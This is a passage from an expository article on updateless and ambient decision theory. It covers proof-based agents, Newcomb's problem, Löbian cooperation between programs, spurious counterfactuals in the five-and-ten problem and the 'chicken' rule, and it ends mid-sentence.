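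Once an agent has proved that F(A) = U, the utility function F gives it a moral argument for every possible action. If A = X, then F(A) = F(X). Since F(A) = U and F(X) = Z, this proves "if A = X, then U = Z". This helps when there are many actions, such as when each action is a whole policy. An agent that needs a separate proof for each policy can only consider a few of them, but a single proof of F(A) = U covers them all, and the agent can then look for the input that maximizes F.

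The agent has to prove F(A) = U without knowing whether A is 1 or 2, and this is enough to fix F for both actions. The truth of the equation alone would not be enough, because it concerns only the action the agent takes. If the agent takes one box, the equation is true of every function with F(1) = 1,000,000, whatever F(2) is. The proof that F is fixed for both actions is as follows.

1. Suppose F and G are both utility functions but differ at a possible action X. Then the agent can prove F(X) = Z and G(X) = Z′, where Z and Z′ are different numbers.
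2. It can therefore prove "if A = X, then U = Z" and "if A = X, then U = Z′".
3. U can't equal both, so it can prove A ≠ X.
4. Every conditional that begins "if A = X" is now provable, including one with a higher promise than any honest argument offers. The agent performs X, or some other action that it has refuted in the same way.
5. The theory then proves both that the agent takes this action and that it doesn't, so the theory is inconsistent.

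If the theory is consistent and the agent has time for the last few steps, F and G must therefore agree on every possible action. Nesov's own proof ends with the contradictory consequences of X. Steps 4 and 5 are needed because the theory proves A ≠ X for every action X the agent doesn't take, so a proof of A ≠ X isn't by itself a sign of inconsistency. The result applies to what the agent can prove before it acts, not to everything the theory can prove. For an agent that takes one box, the theory also proves G(A) = U for the function with G(1) = 1,000,000 and G(2) = 7.

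F is the function from actions to results. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent inside its environment doesn't start with this function. Once the agent has its moral arguments, it could discard the original definition of U, because the definition of A determines which action the agent takes, and the moral argument for that action then determines U. In Newcomb's problem, the agent starts with separate definitions of A and U and ends with a definition of A and two statements that give U in terms of A.

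One commenter suggested requiring the problem to supply the function from the start, by writing the world program as world(X), where X ranges over possible agents. The agent would find the best X and imitate it, and could then prove facts about its own decision without generating contradictions. But this only works if nothing else in the world depends on the agent's choice, and a participant in a related discussion asked how anyone could check that. Someone could copy the agent's code, rename every symbol, run it in an emulator inside a browser on a simulated computer, and put the result in the world program along with a planet and a few billion people. The function world(X) would then treat the copy's output as fixed while it varied X, which is the same error causal decision theory makes about the predictor.

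### Worlds without utilities of their own

Nesov therefore concludes that the worlds corresponding to untaken actions need no utilities of their own. The preference of an agent that takes one box defines only one number, the utility of the actual world, even though the agent may seem to have an opinion about how good the world would be if it took both. The figure of 1,000 for taking both boxes comes from a proof about that number, so nobody has to list the two-box world or assign it a utility.

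Defining utility this way spares the writer a separate list of worlds with a score for each, but the writer still determines how the alternatives compare, partly through instructions that may never take effect. For an agent that takes one box, the 0 in the first line of the world program never ends up in the opaque box, but it still affects what the agent can prove about taking both. If we change the 0 to 500,000, the agent still takes one box and U is still 1,000,000, but the utility it can prove for taking both rises from 1,000 to 501,000. If we change the 0 to 2,000,000, the agent takes both.

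Nesov's conclusion also doesn't cover worlds that an observation rules out. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays only if its U counts the tails branch, so the definition of U has to include the final balance in each branch and each branch's prior weight of one half.

The agent's proofs about untaken actions are also not guaranteed to be sensible. The uniqueness result shows that they agree with each other, but they could all still be misleading, and Löb's theorem can produce this failure.

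### The theory and the agent outside it

A commenter objected that Nesov's construction relies on two facts about the agent that its theory doesn't include as axioms: the agent has limited computing time, and it performs the action with the highest promise instead of merely proving that the promise is highest. The argument about knowing one's action therefore needs some other way to get from "action 1 has the highest promise" to "A = 1". The commenter thought this step required a special rule of inference, and that the absurd result was a good reason to leave such a rule out.

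Nesov replied that there is no such rule, and that the agent acts without ever proving A = 1. The theory proves A = 1 from the way A is defined. For any program that halts and returns a number, there is a formula w(x) such that the theory proves w(n) if the program returns n, and proves "not w(n)" for every other number n. The axiom that defines A is w(A). If the agent performs action 1, the theory proves w(1), and from w(1) and w(A) it proves A = 1. The rule "perform the action with the highest promise" therefore enters the theory as part of the code that defines A. The commenter accepted this.

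I think this reply settles the question about the action rule but is less complete about time. The limit on the search is also in the code, but the argument still needs the agent to find the absurd promise before the search ends, which depends on the order in which it looks for proofs.

Nesov later tried to move the decision rule into the theory. In *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, he adds an axiom for every sentence S and every utility u: if S being provable would make U equal u, and U can't be higher than u, then S is true. The agent introduces a new symbol B with no other meaning, and performs action 1 if it finds a proof of B and action 2 if it finds a proof of "not B". Suppose action 1 yields 10, action 2 yields 5, and U can't exceed 10. If B were provable, the agent would perform action 1 and U would be 10, so the axiom makes B true. The agent finds the proof of B and performs action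 1. The formal system serves as the preference, and the agent follows it.

A commenter showed that these axioms lead to inconsistency. Let v be an upper bound on U that the theory can easily prove, and let S be the false sentence 0 = 1. The axiom then states that if "0 = 1 is provable" implies U = v, then 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the implication must be false, so the theory proves that 0 = 1 is provable and that U is not v. The theory therefore also proves that every sentence is provable, which reduces each axiom to "if U = u, then S". If the theory can also prove that U has one of finitely many values, it proves every sentence S.

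Nesov agreed that the axioms don't work as stated. Someone also suggested replacing the conditional with a rule of inference, which would let the theory derive S but not reason backwards from "not S", but wasn't confident that this would help. The original construction avoids the problem because the theory only supplies proofs, and the agent acts on them from outside the theory. The first commenter found this separation suspicious.

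### Utility from the universal prior

In a 2011 post, *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to LessWrong, suggested a fixed definition of utility in terms of the universal prior. He wanted to get around the difficulty of detecting people, or even paperclips, in the execution history of an arbitrary physics program.

The universal prior, P, assigns a probability to every finite string of 0s and 1s. Roughly, P(x) is the chance that a universal computer outputs x when it runs a random program. No algorithm can calculate P exactly, but P has a precise definition that refers to all possible programs. Some of those programs simulate worlds that contain the agent, and their output depends on what the agent does. P(x) is a fixed number, so the agent influences it only in the same sense that an agent that takes one box influences the output of the Newcomb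 program.

Suppose we choose a string that describes the shape of a paperclip, define U as the probability of that string under P, and connect the agent to the internet. Slepnev expects that a sufficiently capable agent would find our world among the programs, find itself in it, and cover it with paperclip shapes visible from as many points of view as possible. The definition of U doesn't mention our world or its physics, which come in only through the agent's reasoning about P.

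Utility defined in this way doesn't have to be a sum over worlds. Let a be a string that describes a paperclip and b a string that describes a staple. Slepnev considers an agent that wants a balance between the two and so minimises |P(a) − P(b)|. For example, suppose P consists of two programs, each with a weight of one half, and each program outputs either a or b.

| | Program 2 outputs a | Program 2 outputs b |
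|---|---|---|
| Program 1 outputs a | 1 | 0 |
| Program 1 outputs b | 0 | 1 |

The entries are the values of |P(a) − P(b)|, so lower is better. The best output for one program depends on what the other outputs. No pair of separate scores can reproduce this table because, as in the vaccine example, the two diagonals have different totals. If U were P(a), the two programs' contributions would add up, and the agent would look like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. An agent that wants the balance still optimises a single number, but it doesn't look like an expected utility maximiser from inside any of the programs.

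Another contributor suggested a version in which the agent influences the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts. He worried that the agent seemed to control mathematical facts far beyond what any computer could settle. But this influence is only logical dependence, and a number can depend on the agent's output even if the agent can never calculate it.

Choosing is harder because the agent can't calculate P. It can't in general expect to prove "if A = X, then U = u" with an exact value for u, so it would have to compare bounds or estimates. Slepnev leaves this to a "powerful math intuition device" that nobody has built.

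It is also unclear how much easier describing a paperclip by a string is than finding one in an execution history. A commenter noted that the quantum state of a piece of computer memory looks nothing like the string stored in it. Someone answered that a fairly short program could convert one into the other. A third participant doubted this, and thought that finding and interpreting the memory might take more information than describing the universe and the string together. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* gives its agents a similar kind of utility, and accepts that they would care about anything a short enough program could decode into the concepts they value. A commenter on that post noted that a prior built from ordinary programs leaves out universes that no computer can simulate. Giving the programs access to an oracle would include some of these universes, but the commenter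 didn't know how to make a UDT agent care about all mathematical structures.

Slepnev warned people not to use the method. Someone with good intentions might identify the strings that describe happy human brains and tell an AI to make them more probable. He thought this could work, and might even be better than an AI with no regard for people, but would still sacrifice many human values. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may also be "malign" when used for prediction, because some of its programs contain agents that could shape the predictions for their own purposes. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* is by a sceptic who had never found this argument convincing.

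A definition can also try to capture human values. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, takes up Nick Bostrom's idea of specifying a goal indirectly, by describing a process that would work out what is worth wanting. Christiano's version amounts to code that would produce the utility value if someone ran it for an extremely long time. He thought it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

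Christiano later explained that he wanted a different definition partly because his relied on the decisions of hypothetical people very unlike real ones, who might reach bad conclusions. His main concern was that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A newer version therefore defines utility through questions about people and the future that such an AI should find easy to answer. The same concern applies to the universal prior and to any other preference in Nesov's sense, because an agent can't use even a correct definition of utility if it can't work out how that utility depends on its actions.

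## Choosing an action by proving its consequences

Slepnev had already written an algorithm that works out this dependence in simple worlds. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the agent program agent() has access to its own source code and to that of the world program world(). Slepnev wanted to write a single agent() that would make world() return as high a number as possible in many different worlds, without knowing beforehand which world it would run in.

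### The search

In pseudocode, the algorithm is:

```
def agent():
    best_action  = default_action
    best_utility = minus infinity
    for each proof of length at most n:
        if it proves "agent() == a implies world() == u",
           where a is a possible action and u is a number:
            if u > best_utility:
                best_action, best_utility = a, u
    return best_action
```

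"Implies" is the material conditional, so the agent searches for Nesov's moral arguments, with agent() and world() in place of A and U. The programmer picks the maximum proof length n. There are finitely many proofs up to that length and each takes finite time to check, so the search always ends. If it finds no suitable proof, the agent needs a default, and Slepnev suggested a random action or zero.

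The agent never runs world(). If it did, world() would call agent(), which would run world() again, and neither would finish. A proof can refer to the output of agent() without running agent(), just as we can prove that x + 1 is greater than x without knowing x.

The agent also needs its own source code, because some proofs about agent() depend on how the code defines it. A text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, but a program can contain instructions for building its own text. This Python program prints itself:

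```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text with a gap, marked %r. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of that text, which gives the whole program, and prints the result. (\n stands for a line break, and %% comes out as a single %.) Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Slepnev's agent can use this trick to build the text that defines agent() and world(), then pass it to the proof search instead of printing it.

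### Newcomb's problem, line by line

As before, action 1 is taking the opaque box alone and action 2 is taking both:

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The proof for action 1 is:

1. Suppose agent() == 1.
2. Since 1 ≠ 2, the test "agent() == 2" fails on both lines.
3. The first line therefore sets opaque to 1,000,000, and the second sets extra to 0.
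4. world() returns 1,000,000 + 0 = 1,000,000.
5. Therefore agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000.

The proof for action 2 is:

1. Suppose agent() == 2.
2. The test "agent() == 2" succeeds on both lines.
3. The first line therefore sets opaque to 0, and the second sets extra to 1,000.
4. world() returns 0 + 1,000 = 1,000.
5. Therefore agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000.

The only fact about agent() that either proof uses is that both calls return the same number, which holds because agent() is a constant program. The agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1, so world() returns 1,000,000.

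Since the agent takes one box, "agent() == 2" is false, and the conditional about taking both boxes is true only for that reason. "agent() == 2 implies world() == 7" is true for the same reason. But the agent found the conditional with 1,000 in it by tracing the code, without using the fact that it would not take both boxes. To learn which of its two conditionals has a false "if" part, it would have to prove which action it takes. If its theory is consistent, it can't do this in time to use the proof.

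A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that the agent can't find any competing conditionals either, if its theory is consistent and the limit on proof length leaves room for a few extra lines. If the agent could prove two different utilities for an action, it could prove that it doesn't take that action, and then prove an absurdly high utility for it. The same reasoning makes Nesov's utility function unique. The agent therefore proves exactly one utility for each action, 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both.

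Another reader asked why the agent can't follow this argument itself, conclude that it won't take both boxes, and so produce the contradiction. The reader then answered that the argument assumes the theory is consistent, which the agent can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So even after finding both conditionals, the agent can't rule out that the rest of the search will find one with a better outcome for action 2.

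The agent usually can't infer whether "agent() == 1" is true, but as Nesov observes, it can make that statement true or false by choosing. If it makes the statement true, whatever it has proved to follow from the statement also becomes true, which is how the agent can influence a program whose output is already settled.

### Finding the dependence in the code

In the program above, the predictor calls agent() by name. Nesov compares this with two other ways of writing the same problem. In one, the predictor runs its own program, agent2(), which computes the same output as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way:

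```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

In the other, the world program receives the agent's action as a parameter:

```
def world3(action):
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The parameter in world3 seems to show what the agent controls. Suppose the agent trusts it, treats agent2() as fixed, and compares the parameter's two values.

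| agent2() returns | world3(1) | world3(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

Action 2 is better by 1,000 in both rows, so the agent takes both boxes. But agent2() has the same output as agent(), so it also returns 2, and the agent gets 1,000. The entries 1,001,000 and 0 can never occur. The parameter correctly describes one of the two ways the result depends on the agent's choice, but the agent mistakenly treats it as a complete description.

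Nesov fixes this by removing the parameter. A program that returns world3(agent()) has no inputs, and substituting the code of world3 turns it into world2(). The agent then has to find every dependence by proof, including the one through agent2(). If it proves "agent2() == agent()", it can replace one call with the other and finish as in the original problem.

How hard it is to prove that agent() == agent2() depends on the code. If agent2() is a copy of agent() with the variables renamed, a proof can match the two step by step. If agent2() computes the same output in a very different way, there may be no short proof. Suppose the agent can't prove what agent2() returns or that the two outputs are equal. It can then prove only that agent() == 2 implies world2() returns either 1,000 or 1,001,000, and that agent() == 1 implies world2() returns either 0 or 1,000,000. Slepnev's search requires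 a proof of a single value, so it finds nothing and returns the default action.

One commenter thought the search was unnecessary because the agent could replace every call to agent() with 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and pick the better action. Slepnev conceded that his algorithm adds little when the calls are easy to find. It helps with a program like world2(), where replacing the visible call leaves agent2() unchanged. Nesov pointed out that the agent might know its own code as agent3(), while the world program uses agent1() for the action and agent2() for the prediction. The world program then contains no call to agent3() to replace, but the agent can still act correctly if it proves that all three programs have the same output.

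### What changes from Dai's scheme

Dai's and Slepnev's procedures have corresponding parts:

| | Dai's 2009 rule | Slepnev's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Object of preference | Histories of programs P1, P2, … | The number world() returns |
| Source of consequences | Mathematical intuition, giving P_Y(E) | Proofs of "agent() == a implies world() == u" |
| Utility function | U(E), separate from the programs | Part of the code of world() |
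| Choice | Highest Σ P_Y(E) × U(E) | Highest proved u |
| Observations | Input X | No input, but the output can be a policy |

The largest change is that proofs replace P_Y. In *Ambient Decision Theory*, Nesov describes the new theory as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic instead of a mathematical intuition module. Dai's agent needs a probability for every vector of histories under every output. Slepnev's agent must prove that an action yields a specific utility before it can consider that action, and it cannot use a consequence that is merely likely.

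In return, the procedure no longer relies on an unspecified subroutine. A commenter's example shows how such a subroutine, a "mathematical intuition", can mislead the agent. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent takes action 1 and 5 if it takes action 2. The mathematical intuition assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and to "action 2 implies a utility of 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000. Both conditionals are then true, the first because the agent doesn't take action 1. Penalising a mathematical intuition for believing falsehoods is therefore not enough to make it safe. Slepnev concluded that such a module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", and that decision theory depends on the difference between truth and provability. Requiring proof prevents this mistake as long as the agent can't prove the misleading conditional,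 but Löb's theorem sometimes makes such conditionals provable.

The utility function is part of world(), which Slepnev called "utility()" in his original email. Its code describes what happens and computes how good the outcome is. If the agent cares about several possible worlds, the same code has to compute each one and combine the results. The weights that Dai put on separate programs become ordinary numbers in the code.

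Observations are harder to place, since agent() has no parameters. One commenter wanted world() to pass information to agent(), such as which player it is. Nesov preferred to let the agent's output be a program with parameters, which it chooses "without regard for observation" and which then responds to whatever it observes. In other words, the output is a policy. Counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor can then be written like this:

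```
def world():
    policy = agent()
    gives  = policy("heads") == "give $100"
    heads  = 0 if gives else 100
    tails  = 10100 if gives else 100
    return (heads + tails) / 2
```

The agent can prove that a policy of giving yields (0 + 10,100)/2 = 5,050 and that a policy of refusing yields 100, so it returns the policy of giving. The coin only determines which part of the policy applies. UDT1.1 makes the same choice by summing over the histories that each policy might produce.

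### A simulator and a correlator

If updateless reasoning depends on noticing that agent2() matches agent(), perhaps causal reasoning is what remains when an agent can't notice this. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a 2012 LessWrong post, develops the idea by splitting an agent into three modules:

- The Simulator runs a program without parameters for up to L steps. If the program finishes, the agent knows its output.
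- The Correlator compares the source code of two programs and looks for a proof, up to some length, that they return the same output.
- The Executive divides time between these modules, tries to get them to prove moral arguments, and returns the best action it finds.

The post defines a causal agent as one with a Simulator but no Correlator. It can't learn its own output, or a copy's, by simulation, because the simulation would have to simulate itself and would never end. The agent therefore treats every program it can't finish running as a separate unknown. It adopts some probability distribution over the unknowns other than its own output and maximises expected utility.

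In world2(), this agent treats the output of agent2() as an unknown that its own choice doesn't affect. This is the same as the causal calculation for Newcomb's problem, so the agent takes both boxes whatever probability it gives to each output. An agent with a Correlator proves that agent2() == agent(), which leaves one unknown instead of two, so it takes one box.

A commenter asked whether the causal agent picks one call at random as "myself" when a world program calls the same function twice, as the original Newcomb program does. The reply was that even a causal agent knows that it controls both calls, so it takes one box. To represent the usual dispute, one has to give the predictor's function a different name. This seems to be a weakness of the definition, because a causal agent takes one box in world() and both boxes in world2(), although both programs represent the same problem and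 return the same number if the agent takes one box.

It is also unclear whether the modules can do all the necessary reasoning. Suppose f() and g() both take too long to run. To show that f() + g() equals g() + f(), an agent normally uses the general law that addition is commutative. Running the programs or comparing their code doesn't provide that law. The proposal's author derived it by comparing definitions of addition, but conceded that the Correlator would then have to work on arbitrary programs, not just those in the world program. This would make the Correlator look much more like a general theorem prover.

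The post also applies the design to a predictor with far less computing time than the agent. An agent that simulates such a predictor to the end might treat its output as fixed and take both boxes, which the predictor could foresee. The Executive is therefore supposed to start with small budgets, so that the Correlator proves early that the agent and predictor are equal. The post does not prove that this would happen. The two programs also have different time limits, so the Correlator would need more than matching text to prove them equal.

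### Cooperation by proof

Slepnev had already used proof search in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *AI cooperation in practice*, programs A and B each have access to both programs' source code. A searches for a proof that A and B return the same value. If it finds one, it returns 1 (cooperate). Otherwise, it returns 0 (defect). B does the same, possibly with a different proof system and a different limit on proof length.

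Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012) describes a simple program that builds its own source code and cooperates only if the other player's code is identical. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one. But it would defect if the other player's code had one extra space, whereas A and B can cooperate even if their code is very different.

The proof is on a wiki page that Slepnev posted under his username, Cousin it. It follows Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths. Let E be the sentence "A and B return the same value". Let N be a length that both searches can cover, and let k be a much smaller number. In outline:

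1. Both programs can see from the code that if each finds a proof of E within length N, both return 1, and so E is true.
2. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S equivalent to "if both systems prove S within length k, then E".
3. If both systems prove S within length k, they can extend that proof to a proof of E within length N, because N leaves enough room.
4. By step 1, E is then true. So if both systems prove S within length k, E is true, and this is what S states. Both systems have therefore proved S.
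5. If the proof of S in step 4 itself fits within length k, the condition in S is met. Both systems can check this and prove E, so both programs return 1.

Step 5 looks suspicious because k has to exceed the length of a proof that mentions k. A reader asked whether this would push k past the length limit. Slepnev had only a rough argument that it wouldn't, based on the idea that the length of the proof depends on how complicated the expressions for the numbers are, not on how large the numbers are. For example, "10 to the power 100" is a short expression for a huge number. Later work proved a version of Löb's theorem with explicit length limits, which confirms that two copies of a similar program cooperate when the limit is large enough.

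A also defects against a program that always defects. If it cooperated, it would have found a proof that the two outputs match, and that proof would be wrong. Several readers thought this led to a paradox, because if A defects, the outputs do match, so A should be able to prove this and cooperate. Slepnev replied that the outputs do match but A can't prove it. The argument that A defects assumes that A's proof system is correct, which A can't prove. So A runs its search to the end, finds no proof, and returns 0.

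Slepnev later learned that academics already studied games between programs that read each other's code, and wrote about this in *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*. As far as he knew, the academics had not discovered the version based on Löb's theorem. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analysed such programs with provability logic, the logic of statements about what a theory can prove.

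Slepnev wrote the rule "cooperate if you can prove we match" into this program's code, so it compares no payoffs, unlike the utility-maximising agent from the Newcomb example. The utility-maximising agent can handle a symmetric game against a program that it can prove equivalent to itself. With the earlier payoffs, it proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. If the payoffs differ slightly between the players, their programs are no longer equivalent, and Slepnev thought this "breaks everything".

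A commenter tried to extend the Löb argument to this case. Suppose there is a short proof that each player cooperates if and only if the other does. Each can then prove that cooperating yields more, so each cooperates, which should make the supposition provable. Slepnev pointed out that an agent that has proved this about cooperating still can't prove that it will cooperate, because its search might still find a proof that defecting yields even more. To rule that out, it would have to prove its own theory consistent. Nesov suggested stopping the search as soon as the agent proves that cooperating yields more. Slepnev thought this would probably work, but only because the program gives cooperation a special status in advance. In a game with many actions, someone would have to decide which outcome the program should try to reach.

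He also doubted that any improvement could handle games in general. If an algorithm played every game well against itself, its results would give a unique fair answer to every bargaining problem, which the bargaining literature makes look very unlikely. In one of his examples, two programs each output a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each program gets the amount it output, and otherwise both get nothing. A utility maximiser of the proposed kind outputs 5 against itself, but its best reply to a program that always outputs 9 is 1. A player who expects to face the utility maximiser therefore does better by submitting "return 9".

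### Where the algorithm applies

Benson-Tilsen (2014) restates Slepnev's model formally and describes the setting as a deterministic universe that the agent knows. Uncertainty about the universe has to be written into the world program as a weighted average. World programs also have to be what Slepnev calls "fair", meaning that their result depends on what agent() returns and not on how agent() computes it. If world() could inspect the agent's code or measure its running time, it could penalize any particular agent, and no agent would do well in every world program.

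The method also gives "could" a meaning only when the agent reasons about itself. Slepnev warned that an agent using it to reason about another agent's options would "fail miserably". If the other program is simple enough to run, the agent can prove what that program returns, and can then prove any claim about what would follow from a different output.

Even for its own actions, the agent has no independent standard to approximate. In the travelling salesman problem, a route's length doesn't depend on how we search for the shortest one, so we can measure how far a quick method falls short. A commenter pointed out that in Slepnev's construction, "what would happen if the agent did this" is part of the procedure that chooses the action. Slepnev answered that we can still compare agents from the outside by running each in the same world program and seeing what the program returns. That works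 for toy problems where we can see which part of the program is the agent.

In most realistic worlds, an agent can't prove an exact utility for any action. One commenter proposed that the agent look for proofs of "if X and agent() == a, then world() == u", where X is an extra assumption, and give less weight to results that need a longer X. Slepnev replied that X could be "false", a very short assumption from which every utility follows. A commenter noted that in some logics a contradiction doesn't imply everything, which blocks this step, but nobody in the discussion worked out a version using such a logic.

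The computation needed to find a proof is another obstacle. Slepnev guessed that the cooperation proof would have a length of about 10,000, so finding it could mean trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. A commenter estimated that blind search could reach a length of about 50 on a home computer, 100 with a worldwide effort, and 500 with a computer the size of the universe. Slepnev suggested that a more realistic agent might get proofs from others, for example from books on game theory, and only have to check them.

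The programmer also has to choose the length limit, and nothing in the world program indicates how high is enough. If the limit is too low, the agent misses proofs it needs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant". He also explained that an agent can't just drop the limit and stop at the first proof it finds for each action, because the proven conditional might be true only because the agent believes it and therefore takes a different action.

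## Misleading proofs about actions not taken

Slepnev worried about spurious counterfactuals, which are provable conditionals that give the wrong outcome for an action the agent doesn't take. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Some reasonable-looking agents take the $5 because they prove that taking the $10 would get them nothing.

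### How an agent proves its way to $5

*Embedded Agency* describes one such agent. Write A for the number agent() returns and U for the number world() returns.

```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    for each proof of length at most n:
        if it proves "(A = 5 implies U = x) and (A = 10 implies U = y)",
           where x and y are 0, 5 or 10, and x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
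```

The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 is better, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes, so we would expect the search to fail. But let S be the statement "taking 5 gives 5, and taking 10 gives 0".

1. Suppose PA proves S. If n is high enough, the agent finds a proof that favours the $5, so it returns 5.
2. world() then returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
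3. "A = 10" is false, so "A = 10 implies U = 0" is true, and the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, and PA can carry it out. PA therefore proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

PA proves nothing false here. It also proves from the definition of world() that taking the $10 gives 10. Together with S, this implies only that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is true. More thinking doesn't help the agent, because it never takes the $10 and so never sees its prediction fail.

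In this world, S is true exactly when the agent takes the $5, so the agent's rule amounts to "if I can prove that I will take the $5, take it". But a proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it, and *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* shows this with a higher-stakes example. An agent can drink coffee (utility 1) or kill itself (utility −100), and its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will. By Löb's theorem it can prove this, so it kills itself.

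People don't seem to get stuck like this. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind", when asked what would happen if she took the $5, but she still sees that $5 is less than $10. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it never chooses that option.

### What the argument assumes

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 1 on the grounds that the argument conflates "S is provable" with "the agent's search finds a proof of S". The agent might find some other proof first and act on it. If the programmer wrote the agent to look only for a proof of S, the step works, but then the failure is hardly surprising.

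The objection is right that the step depends on the agent's code. The agent above accepts only proofs that favour the $5, so a genuine proof that the $10 is better has no effect on it. If the agent instead searched for proofs that favour the $10 and defaulted to the $5, it would take the $10.

Ordinary Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but this agent reads proofs only up to length n. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources. An agent's limits therefore don't necessarily protect it from Löb's theorem, although a very low limit would stop this agent from finding S.

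Slepnev's original algorithm does better because it checks every proof up to its limit before it chooses. If it found a proof of S, it would also find the ordinary proof that taking the $10 gives 10, which is more than 5. A proof of S therefore wouldn't make it take the $5, and step 1 fails. It would choose wrongly only if it proved that the $5 yields more than 10 and then took it, but then PA would have proved something false. This protection works only if the ordinary proof about the $10 fits within the limit.

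If an agent stops searching at the first proof it accepts, its choice depends on the order of the search. Suppose it checks short proofs first and accepts any proof that gives a utility for both actions. It takes the $10, because the intended proof is very short. But if world() is replaced with a program that provably does the same thing but is hard to predict, the intended proof has to work through the complicated code, and a spurious proof that skips the code may now be the shortest.

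### A valid proof that does harm

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. Slepnev constructed a concrete case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent receives a proof from another program, Q, and checks it before acting.

```
def world():
    if agent(Q()) == 1: return 5
    return 10

def agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some a and u,
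       agent(Q()) == a implies world() == u, and
       agent(Q()) != a implies world() <= u:
        return a
    otherwise choose an action some other way
```

The condition requires a proof that action a is the best available. The proof has to mention agent(Q()) instead of agent(P) because a proof is never long enough to contain itself.

Let X be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5". Slepnev writes Q as a program that searches all possible proofs for one of X. If X is provable, Q finds the proof and passes it to the agent, which checks it and returns 1, so world() returns 5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof and takes the action worth 5, although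 every other action is worth 10.

The proof contains no mistake, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't use just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can make it choose arbitrary actions.

Q is malicious, but an agent's own search could also find a misleading proof by accident. Suppose world() runs a long computation before it returns 10. The valid proof that action 2 is best becomes longer, but the spurious proof for action 1 doesn't need to cover the branch with the computation, so it stays about the same length. A programmer might reasonably have the agent start with the actions that are likely to have short proofs, and that agent could find the spurious proof first. If the long computation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof could lead the agent to the right action.

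### Settling for enough

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to comparing actions. A maximiser needs a utility for each action it doesn't take, and it gets those utilities from conditionals whose "if" parts are false. A satisficer only needs a proof that some action yields at least a fixed amount of utility, such as 7. If it takes that action, the "if" part of the proven conditional is true, so it gets at least that amount as long as the theory is sound, meaning that everything the theory proves is true.

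In the five-and-ten problem, a satisficer with a threshold of 7 takes the $10. This repair needs no more computing power than an ordinary proof search, so a bounded agent can use it. However, someone has to choose the threshold. If it is 5, the agent may take either bill, and if it is 11, the agent finds no acceptable action.

An obvious improvement is to give the agent a fallback action and let it switch if it can prove that another action is better. Fallenstein calls this agent a "meliorizer" and shows that it has the same problem. Suppose the fallback is the $10. The agent may prove that taking the $10 yields 1 and taking the $5 yields 5, and switch. Because it then doesn't take the $10, the claim about the $10 is vacuously true. Realistic agents can rarely prove that an action is the best one, but this doesn't remove the problem, because comparing an action with a single untaken alternative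 is enough to cause it.

### Playing chicken

Nesov's repair lets the agent compare actions. Before looking for consequences, the agent checks, for each action a, whether its theory proves that it doesn't take a. If it finds such a proof, it takes a immediately. This rule is called "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose an agent with this rule faces the five-and-ten problem, and suppose PA proves S. PA also proves that taking the $10 gives utility 10. Both statements can hold only if the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA proves A ≠ 10. The agent finds this proof and takes the $10, which means PA has proved something false. So if PA is sound, it doesn't prove S. For the same reason, it proves no other misleading conditional about either bill. The agent is left with the conditionals that taking the $5 gives utility 5 and taking the $10 gives utility 10, so it takes the $10.

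The agent never has to carry out its threat. The rule works because including it in the code changes what a sound theory can prove about the agent.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* combines the rule with unlimited proof search. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. If we ask it about a program that searches all of PA's proofs for a certain sentence, the answer tells us whether the sentence is provable. Slepnev's agent does the following:

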